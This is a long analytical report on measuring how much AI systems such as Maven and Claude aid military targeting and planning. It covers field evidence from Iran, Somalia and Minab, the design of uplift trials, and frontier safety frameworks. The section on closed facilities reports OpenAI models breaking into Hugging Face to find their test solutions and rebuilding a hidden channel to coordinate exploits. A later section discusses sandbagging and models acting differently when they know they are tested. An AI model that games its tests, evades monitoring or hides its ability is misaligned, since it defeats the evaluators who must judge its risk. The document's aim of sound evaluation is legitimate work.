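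The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its most important AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department missed the deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status. The strategy also requires the armed forces to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. A trial comparing two groups of planners would be hard to finish in that time, and the staff might be using a newer model when the results came out.

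### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's effect comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It reports that about 20 people in the targeting cell of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The corps developed much of Maven during Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that end with units firing at practice targets.

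The comparison may not count the same kinds of people on both sides. The 18th Airborne's 20 people were members of its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" 2,000 people, who could include analysts and support staff elsewhere. If they do, a fair count for the 18th Airborne would add its analysts elsewhere and the programmers at 21 or more companies who worked on the software.

It is also unclear whether "performance" means targets per hour, the time from detection to firing, or the share of correct decisions. Probasco relied on interviews with people from the corps, the Pentagon and contractors, and on a visit to one development exercise. This was reasonable for a study that examined how the Army built the software and deliberately left out operational details. But CSIS now presents the comparison as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, and readers need a log of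 targets and times to judge it as one.

Exercises are easier than wars in some ways. No civilians are at risk, and the developers are nearby. When changing weather made the vision software less accurate, soldiers worked with the developers to improve it, which a unit under attack might not be able to do.

The right baseline would be the same corps in 2023 with its ordinary tools, which were twenty years newer than those of the Iraq invasion. If better satellites, networks and computers would have cut the staff from 2,000 to 200 anyway (an invented figure), Maven would account for a tenfold reduction instead of a hundredfold one. Some of that reduction would come from access to data, because Army units without Maven couldn't easily get satellite images.

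Tech Brew later applied this figure to the war in Iran. It wrote in 2026 that AI apparently helped cut the work of 2,000 analysts to about 20 people there, but Probasco's comparison came from exercises that ended before the war.

Army leaders hope that units with Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of staff time, including any second opinion.

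### A thousand targets in a day

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes The Washington Post's report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, thanks in part to AI. Kane and Chaudhry cite the same report but write that Central Command used Claude and Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. These are different claims, since a staff could list 1,000 targets and strike 600 of them, or strike 1,000 from a list that people had finished a year earlier.

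The target counts come from the forces that carried out the campaign. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the first day was roughly three times as busy as the average. Armed forces usually prepare the opening of a war long in advance, so many of the first day's targets probably came from deliberate targeting. Software that speeds up dynamic targeting would matter more in later weeks, once the Iranians had moved their launchers.

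Estimates of what would have happened without Maven vary widely. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but gives no source for the earlier capacity. Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison has a clearer baseline, but the country, the opponent and the generation of weapons were all different.

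Targets are also only one of the things that limit a day's strikes:

strikes per day = the smallest of (approved targets, weapons ready, aircraft and ships in range)

Suppose US forces had enough weapons, aircraft and ships for 1,000 strikes on the first day. If their staffs could have approved 950 targets without Maven, Maven's uplift was 50 strikes, however many targets it listed. If they could have approved only 100, its uplift was 900, which would justify CSIS's "tenfold". The published figures are consistent with both cases.

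Kane and Chaudhry also cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a day, from Manson's book. This is almost fifteen times the campaign's daily average, so it probably describes how many targets the system can process, not how many the military struck.

None of these counts measures whether the strikes achieved their purpose. At the port, the commander couldn't tell from a tally of destroyed vehicles whether the convoys could get through.

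### Israel and China

According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of Israel's armed forces said that one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. Like the 6,000 solutions an hour in DASH-2, this figure measures the software's output, not how many targets were correct or how long people took to check them.

Georgia Tech classes Israel's Gospel and Lavender as decision-support systems because people make the final decision. An Israeli officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he spent about 20 seconds checking each person Lavender had picked out. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

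The public evidence on China is mostly about research and purchasing. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system on the Chinese model DeepSeek. They said it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take a team of planners 48 hours. That would give the team about 17 seconds per scenario. Even if ten planners divided up the scenarios, each would have less than three minutes to assess the forces and terrain in each one, so the 48-hour figure is probably a guess or describes a much simpler task. The Chinese user who ranked targets in Taiwan with Claude's help is better evidence of demand for such software, but doesn't show what China's forces have in service.

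Some NATO allies use Maven itself, according to CSIS, which gives no results for them.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran campaign, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. Breaking Defense reports at least 175 deaths. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

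US officials told The New York Times that investigators had found the United States responsible. According to Klare, Central Command preliminarily concluded that American intelligence maps didn't show that the building had been converted to civilian use. Out-of-date information is therefore the best-supported explanation.

AI's role is much less certain. Klare's summary of the assessment includes the claim that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But the same article describes that role as unclear, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. These accounts don't establish that Maven or Claude proposed the school, ranked it, or read the outdated entry.

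A planner with a paper map could have made the same mistake from the same information. Software might still have contributed by increasing the number of targets until people had too little time to check each one. If a proper check took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours. But software that compared old entries with recent images might have detected the wall. To choose between these possibilities, investigators would need to know when someone last verified the entry, what the software did with it, and how long the approving officer spent on it. A signature alone wouldn't be enough, as witnesses told Congress in a September hearing (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

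### Two earlier strikes

AI's role is clearer in a 2019 strike at Barisha, Syria, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that the attack blew off his right arm and killed two friends. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

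This case at least partly shows what would have happened without the software, because the observers had already missed the vehicle. The software also worked correctly. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was deciding that the people inside were hostile, which better detection would not have prevented.

Few strikes have even this much documentation. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, Central Command's chief technology officer said in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of US strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, but the command "did not know" what part AI had played in them, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Outsiders are unlikely to find this out if the command can't do so for its own strikes.

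### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's study, which Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, looks for an effect across many strikes. Manson reports that Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, so the study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Airwars compiles its Somalia records from American and Somali news reports, military statements, freedom-of-information requests and local social media, according to *Appendix A* (University of California, Los Angeles, 2023). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, and deaths per strike can be calculated from its figures.

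| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the extra deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

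The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance. The two shares, 1 in 7 and 1 in 5, represent about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. With numbers this small, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

The United States had also changed its rules. In March 2017, President Trump issued a directive declaring parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", according to The War Horse. Before then, commanders had needed near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. The general in charge of US forces in Africa said the looser rules allowed faster strikes, and attacks tripled almost immediately, according to the Mail & Guardian. The Intercept's version of the study also mentions that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military used contractors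 more.

The directive came about eight months before Maven, so the study's "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. If, hypothetically, 40 of the 64 earlier strikes came after the directive, strikes would have risen from 5 a month in the months between the directive and Maven to 6.4 a month afterwards. That is a much smaller rise than the table's, from 2.7 to 6.4. Airwars could use the dates in its records to make this comparison with the real figures.

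The death counts are also uncertain. The study's minimums total 104 over four years, while Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole period since 2007. That range includes only incidents with fair evidence or official confirmation, and the study probably includes weaker reports. US forces had confirmed only five deaths, though experts told The Intercept (2020) that relaxed targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

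The military's secrecy about which strikes used Maven is an even bigger obstacle. If the software helped with only a tenth of the 153 strikes, the comparison mostly describes strikes that didn't involve it. Early versions were also poor. Manson writes that their detection accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was below 30%, though this may not apply to Somalia, where developers had collected much of the training footage.

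Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, which is a fair reply to advocates who say it did. The data also don't show that Maven increased harm, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no Pentagon response.

### Records for a fair comparison

Field evidence can establish that people use a system, roughly how much work they give it, and sometimes how it fails. Estimating uplift would require an armed force to record five things for every target or plan:

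- which software and version people used, and at which step;
- what the software proposed, and what people changed or rejected;
- the hours everyone worked, including analysts and contractors elsewhere;
- the rules, weapons and intelligence available at the time;
- the outcome, as judged by assessors who don't know whether the software played a part.

Even with these records, a simple before-and-after comparison could go wrong in the way the Somalia one does. Analysts also need units that hadn't yet received the software:

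effect = (change in units with the software) − (change in units without it)

Suppose one brigade gets the Maven software and its time to write an order falls from 30 hours to 20. Another brigade is still waiting for accounts, and its time falls from 30 hours to 26 because of new training that both received. The software then accounts for 6 of the 10 hours saved. This assumes that the two brigades would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful if the most enthusiastic commanders get accounts first. Where there is a waiting list, the Pentagon could avoid this problem by assigning accounts at random.

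The records could stay secret. An auditor with a security clearance could publish only the difference, and Congress could ask for it. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) already contains questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

Detailed official reviews of harm are possible. In a report that Congress required, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Anyone who repeats the Airwars comparison for the current version of Maven will have less official information to check it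 against.

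## How to measure uplift without producing anything dangerous

Field records rarely show how the same staff would have done without the model. A trial can show this because the evaluator decides who gets the model. But a good test of military planning requires people to write good military plans, which someone else might want to use.

### What could escape from a test

The most obvious hazard of an uplift trial is that it produces usable plans. Suppose a trial collects 500 plans for seizing a port, and experts mark which ones would work and explain how to repair the rest. That archive would help an attacker far more than any single plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded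 them. This tests the feared outcome directly, but it leaves the organisers with a set of graded attack plans to guard.

A target list is dangerous if it names real places or people, even if everything else in the exercise is fictional.

Evaluators can also build a dangerous tool by accident. To bring out a model's full ability, they give it military doctrine, connect it to maps and solvers, refine the prompts for weeks, and perhaps train it not to refuse. The result is a planning assistant that a small state would want to copy.

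Publishing the test lets developers train on it. This may make later scores unreliable, a risk that MA-Bench already faces, and may also make the developers' models better at military planning.

### A trial with two groups

The trial compares teams that have the model with teams that don't, which gives both terms of the uplift formula. The evaluator should write down every step before the first team arrives.

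The evaluator first names an actor and an outcome. For the damaged port, the actor could be junior officers from a small state, and the outcome could be the share of their plans that would open a berth by day ten. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum for participants' prior knowledge. For the chemical tasks, participants needed at least one college-level chemistry course but couldn't have finished a chemistry degree. A planning trial might similarly admit officers who have completed basic training but not staff college.

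The evaluator also decides in advance how large a rise would matter, since almost any result can look alarming or trivial afterwards. In the Amazon trial, the instructions in AI-assisted plans sometimes got expert-level ratings across the domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material rise over public tools only for radiological attacks. Someone who had read only the AI-assisted plans could easily have reported uplift in every domain.

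Both groups get the same baseline tools, including maps, doctrine, spreadsheets, a search engine and a scheduling solver, and only one group gets the model. People who will work without any AI are becoming hard to find. *Cyborg evals*, an online essay, cites a February 2026 update from the evaluation group METR, in which 30% to 50% of surveyed software developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If planners did the same, the trial would lose the tasks on which AI helps most, and the measured uplift would be too low.

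The essay proposes comparing people who have the current model with people who have the next one. That suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it can hide slow change. If each of five new models added six percentage points to the share of viable plans, no single comparison would look alarming, but the total increase would be 30 points. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies, one of whom called this a "boiling frog" problem. Occasionally adding a group with no language model would reveal the cumulative change. For a study of misuse, the baseline should also include the best model anyone can download.

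The evaluator then assigns whole teams at random, because officers who work together share what they learn. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends keeping the same model version throughout the trial. While preparing a cybersecurity study, one of Paskov's interviewees noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update.

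People in the group without the model may use one secretly. The interviewees' remedies include restricted laptops and an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Analysts should report the results both with and without the people who confess, because removing them makes the groups less comparable.

Trained staffs may want a model mainly to improve their own drafts. Gupta and colleagues measured this use separately by having one group plan without the model on the first day and revise with it on the second. But the group that never had the model didn't return for a second day, so some of the improvement could be due to the extra time. A planning trial could fix this by having half of the returning teams revise without the model.

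A program first rejects plans that break hard limits, such as putting two ships at one berth. Two officers then mark each remaining plan without knowing which group wrote it. Before they do, someone else should copy every plan into the same template, since tidier layout may have raised the marks in the CADET experiment. After marking, the officers guess which plans came from teams with the model. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

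The evaluator reports each task separately, along with the hours spent, including time spent checking the model's work. If a model raised supply scores by 20 points and mission analysis scores by zero, the average of 10 would describe neither task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating results. With invented figures, a result might read: "Among teams of junior officers planning invented port operations, access to the model raised the share of viable plans by 17 points (95% interval 5 to 29), compared with the same tools without it, over two weeks in 2027." Applying that result to generals, or to next year's model, would require more evidence.

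### How many teams the trial needs

Suppose teams without the model write viable plans 48% of the time, as people did in DASH-3, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent plans needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.48 and p₂ is 0.65. That comes to 7.85 × 0.477 / 0.0289, or about 130 plans.

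Plans from one team aren't independent, so the correction used for the War College's grades applies here. With ten plans per team and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, n is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so each group needs about 246 plans, or 25 teams.

| Plans per team | Teams per group, correlation 0.1 | Teams per group, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 130 |
| 5 | 37 | 58 |
| 10 | 25 | 48 |
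| 20 | 19 | 44 |

Going from ten plans per team to twenty reduces the number of teams needed per group by only six at the lower correlation, and each team has to work twice as long. If teams differ more than expected, 25 per group will be far too few.

Even the basic version takes a lot of staff time. Fifty teams of four officers, with each team writing one plan a day, would occupy 200 officers for two working weeks. If two graders spent an hour each on each of the 500 plans, grading would take 1,000 hours. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. Gupta and colleagues also cite a trial by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a model from 2023. RAND found no significant difference, but a trial that small could easily miss a rise of 17 points.

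The study needs fewer teams if every team writes five plans with the model and five without. Each team then serves as its own comparison, which removes most of the effect of differences in team skill. The number of plans needed in each condition falls to n(1 − ρ), or about 117, so 24 teams are enough in total. But a team that has seen the model's checklist for opening a port will remember it, and this will probably improve the plans it later writes without the model. Half the teams should therefore start with the model and half without, and the analysts should check whether the order made a difference.

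The 5% significance level is also a choice. For novel claims about cause and effect, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.5%, which would raise the requirement from 25 teams per group to 42. The stricter threshold seems sensible for a claim that will shape policy for years, but it makes less sense for a warning, because a developer who waits for such strong evidence of danger may have released the model by then.

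### What the biology trials found

Biologists have already run trials like this, and the results depended heavily on the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 4.7-fold rise in non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would imply 54% with a model.

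The institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. It also tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to validate the scores. Military graders could validate their own scores by simulating a sample of the plans they pass and fail.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found a large effect on written work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

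*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned, half to each group, to work with or without access to leading models over 39 four-hour sessions. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the group without (6.6%).

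The trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

A planning trial could fail in the same way. The rise from 48% to 65% also doubles the odds, but with a baseline of 6.6%, detecting a doubling takes about 400 independent results per group by the same formula, instead of 130. Asking experts to predict the baseline may not help much, since experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% in the laboratory trial. A pilot is better, because twenty plans are enough to tell whether the success rate is closer to 48% or to 7%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological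 laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot in which researchers watched what volunteers did and how, which can also show where people get stuck.

Scoring each step separately made the laboratory trial much more informative. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Of the participants with models, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models apparently helped people get further without getting many of them to the end. A planning trial that recorded only whether a plan was viable would miss an effect like that.

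The written and laboratory studies used different participants, tasks and scoring, so the difficulty of hands-on work doesn't fully explain the gap between their results. Organisers of a planning trial could check how much of the uplift carries over to practice by having a transport unit drive part of a few schedules on a training area, without telling the unit how the graders judged them.

### Ways to make a task harmless

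Hong and colleagues used harmless cells and viruses, and chose tasks that didn't fit together into a dangerous procedure. Anthropic used invented people and simulated drones for much of its targeting work. Evaluators of military planning have five main options, which they can combine.

| Substitute | What it costs in validity | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented geography and forces | Planners can't use what they know about real places and opponents | Give a few cleared teams matched real and invented versions |
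| Unclassified training scenarios | Models may have seen the scenario or its solution | Change a decisive fact and see whether the plan changes |
| Disaster relief | No opponent tries to break the plan | Add disruptions that respond to the plan |
| Separate steps | Nobody has to make the parts fit together | Have a cleared team build full plans from a sample of answers |
| Closed government facility | Outsiders can't find mistakes | Have a second assessor repeat part of the test by other methods |

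An evaluator who bases a fictional island on a real one should change the quantities that determine the answer, such as sailing times and the number of berths, so that a plan that works on the fictional island would fail on the real one. If only the names change, and the harbour, distances and garrison stay the same, a reader can put the real names back and use the plan. After these changes, a few regional experts could try to identify the real island.

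A disaster relief exercise keeps most of the supply problem of a military operation but has no opponent. To imitate some of an opponent's effect, organisers could close whichever road carried the most tonnes the day before. Real disasters don't close roads this way, but the rule would penalise a team that sends everything down one road. A model may also help with a hurricane but refuse to help with an invasion. In that case, the relief task would give the better estimate of its ability, and the military task would show how well its refusals hold up.

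Whichever substitute they choose, evaluators need to check that a model raises scores on it by about as much as on the military task. If the model adds 20 points on the relief task and five on the military one, the relief task overstates the uplift by a factor of four, even if the same teams finish at the top of both.

Testing each planning step separately is the safest option for the most sensitive subjects. One team might sequence ships for one island while another calculates fuel for a different island, so nobody could assemble their answers into an operation. However, the scores are hard to combine. If teams get each of three steps right 80% of the time, anywhere from 40% to 80% of complete plans could be right, depending on how often the failures fall on the same plans. Even correct answers may not be compatible, for instance if the fuel plan relies on a road that the shipping plan doesn't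 use.

A closed facility allows the most realistic test but makes its result the hardest to trust. The Federation of American Scientists has published a critique of the classified benchmarking process under a US executive order, EO 14409. It argues that when one body both sets the standards and verifies them, nobody with technical expertise is in a position to catch its errors. It proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres as outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a way of using such assessors, who test a developer's safety claims by different methods from the developer's own. (The forum is an industry body for leading AI developers.)

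Secrecy also doesn't contain the model. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions to their own test. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had already found models in training using a hidden channel to coordinate exploits, and after it fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, the models recreated the channel within days. A military evaluator should therefore keep the marking scheme and any real data on machines with no connection to the model. CSIS concludes that safe tests can't and shouldn't perfectly reproduce military systems.

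### Four sample tasks

To test campaign planning, each team gets a file of orders and reports about an invented island, where a peacekeeping force must reopen two ports and a road within thirty days. The force has too few ships to do all three at once. The team submits a sequence of phases, the conditions for moving to the next phase, and the size of its reserve, but writes no orders to units. Halfway through, the organisers announce that one port has silted up. Graders judge whether each phase leaves enough time and supplies for the next, before and after the announcement.

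In the supply test, both groups get a solver and an invented network of depots and towns. In half the scenarios the figures come in clean tables, and in the other half they are scattered through emails, some out of date. The organisers then close two roads. A computer counts how many tonnes arrive late and compares the total with that of the best plan still possible. If the model helps only when the figures are scattered, it helps by finding and interpreting information, since the solver already does the arithmetic.

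**Targeting.** Teams review a file of 100 fictional strike proposals from a war that has ended, rather than finding new targets. The organisers have planted fifteen errors, such as listing a building as a barracks when it became a clinic four years earlier. Teams decide which proposals to send back and give their reasons. The evaluator reports how many errors each team caught and how many sound proposals it rejected, because a team could catch every error by rejecting everything. This tests validation, which the public drone and photograph tests left out, but it doesn't show how much a model would help someone find targets.

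In a wargame, an experienced opposing team plays against teams with and without the model, not knowing which are which. In every game it attacks the road for four turns and then switches to the port. The evaluator records whether the supplies get through and how many turns the defenders take to notice the switch. The rules use abstract units, so the records contain no real weapons data. If one opposing team can't play all fifty games, several can share them, but each should face equal numbers of teams with and without the model.

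### Models and users who fall short of their ability

Invented scenarios are safer, but they also make it more obvious to a model that it is being tested. In the war-decision experiment, telling models that they were being tested changed their choices a great deal. A model could also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence that they tried it spontaneously.

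A trial with human teams gives some protection against a model holding back during a test, because the teams' messages look like ordinary work, with half-finished questions and unrelated complaints. Evaluators can also present the same supply problem in several ways, such as a military exercise, a relief operation and a supermarket's delivery schedule. If a model does much worse on the military version without refusing, it may be holding back, or it may know less about the subject. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists highly variable scores on similar tasks as a possible sign of a fault in the assessment.

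Users can also fail to get the best out of a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the group with access never uploaded an image to one. Results from ordinary users are appropriate for a buyer who plans to hand out accounts without much training, but they understate what a small state could do if it spent six months teaching its planners or hired engineers to build tools around the model.

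An evaluator should also measure how the model performs alone and how well-trained users perform with it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the testing effort to the relevant adversary's resources, and keeping a test version of the model that refuses less often. That version needs at least as much protection as the plans. If a few trained teams gain far more than ordinary teams, average uplift will probably grow as people become more familiar with the software.

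### How long a result lasts

Newer models have often come out by the time a trial of one model is published. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. GPT-5 came out partway through, and participants with access to models could use it from then on, so the trial estimated the effect of having the newest models available that summer. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but the result can't be attributed to any particular model.

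The evaluator can slow this ageing by keeping some tasks secret for later. When a new model appears, running it on those tasks without human participants costs little. A much higher score than the old model's would be a reason to repeat the human trial, while a slightly higher one would let the evaluator rely on the old result a little longer. This resembles what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. The forum also recommends treating results as valid only for a limited time and allowing a margin for better prompts and tools. It suggests running the most expensive human studies periodically instead of for every release.

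As with examination scores, an old positive result is more likely to still hold than an old negative one, although uplift can shrink if the baseline tools improve.

### What to publish and what to keep

The relevant American guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a second draft that was open for comment until March 2025. Its voluntary practices are mainly for the companies that first develop the models, and include measuring misuse risk and disclosing how a company manages it. CSIS similarly wants developers to disclose enough for an auditor to check their methods, but no instructions that would enable misuse.

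Current reporting practice omits much of what an auditor would need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological testing with a reporting standard called STREAM. No report gave full details of how testers elicited the model's capabilities, and none specified what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

An evaluator measuring uplift in military planning can safely publish the definition of the actor, the baseline tools, the model version, the number of teams, the hours of training, and the size of each effect with its margin of error. Vetted researchers could also see the tasks, the marking scheme and the records of how teams used the model. The evaluator should keep the viable plans, the graders' corrections and any specially trained model secure, and destroy them once an auditor has finished. Readers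 need to see an example question to judge the test, so the evaluator should also publish one and stop using it.

Outsiders can check some of the secret parts indirectly. Before the trial, the evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of the marking scheme, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor can later confirm that the evaluator used the original scheme. Similarly, Hong and colleagues used a public source of random numbers to assign the groups, so that nobody could rearrange them without being noticed.

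Someone other than the evaluator should decide what is too dangerous to release. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which weighed the risks and authorised publication. Two of the study's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. A planning trial would do better to leave funders off its board, since a company that pays for a study of its own model has an interest in which results are published.

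Secrecy can also distort the public record. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, three of which the researchers did not expect to publish because of commercial or security concerns. If evaluators publish reassuring results and classify alarming ones, readers will conclude that models help planners less than they do. To prevent this, an evaluator could promise before the trial that, whatever the result, it will announce which broad band the uplift falls in, such as under 5 points, 5 to 15, or over 15. A hostile government would learn little from the band that it couldn't find out by testing the model with its own staff.

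## Whether military planning should be a separate risk category

The leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. Adding military planning to these frameworks would place it beside biological weapons and cyberattacks. Developers would then have a reason to pay for uplift trials, and a high enough result might delay a model's release. But the resulting safeguards might also hinder a relief agency that wants help reopening a port.

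### What the frameworks cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common subjects, and none of the twelve policies lists conventional military capability. Some developers have since revised their policies. The table shows what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover.

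| Policy | Weapons | Other misuse | AI research and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical, biological | No threshold | Automated research; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Chemical, biological | Cyberattacks | AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Automated AI research; misalignment |

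Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including "weapons development". But Anthropic tests only AI research for now. The threshold is also about replacing large teams of top researchers, so it would cover missile design but not the scheduling of an invasion.

METR notes that OpenAI rated two of its early reasoning models a medium risk because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. The same planning help for a conventional attack would not have counted towards any threshold.

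### What governments have done

The US government set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists "conventional military capabilities" among the areas the taskforce would test, alongside nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

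The TRAINS taskforce is a good precedent for testing conventional military ability, but a weak one for setting a threshold, because its announcement doesn't define that ability or identify a level that would cause concern. The taskforce also aims both to keep America ahead in AI and to stop adversaries from misusing American models. These aims can conflict, because a model that is very good at planning military campaigns would help America stay ahead but would also be more dangerous if an adversary misused it.

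The US government went further in its export controls, where it considered AI's help with military planning harmful enough to justify blocking trade. When the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, one of its reasons was that China could use them to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. But the rules set limits on chip performance, which an official can read from a data sheet, so nobody had to measure how much AI helps a planner.

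The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. A commercial model that armies also use isn't exclusively military, so its developer still has duties under the Act. The Act's code of practice names four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers must also look for other serious risks, so they could add military planning without a new law.

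### What a category needs

A useful category needs five things:

- **Severity:** the worst plausible outcome is bad enough to justify delaying a model.
- **Causal share:** the model, and not something the actor already had, makes much of the difference.
- **Measurability:** a test can track that difference.
- **A threshold:** developers can say in advance what level of ability would worry them.
- **A safeguard:** crossing the threshold triggers a step that would reduce the harm.

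OpenAI uses a similar list of criteria. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe risk is one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means the outcome wasn't achievable with the tools of about 2021.

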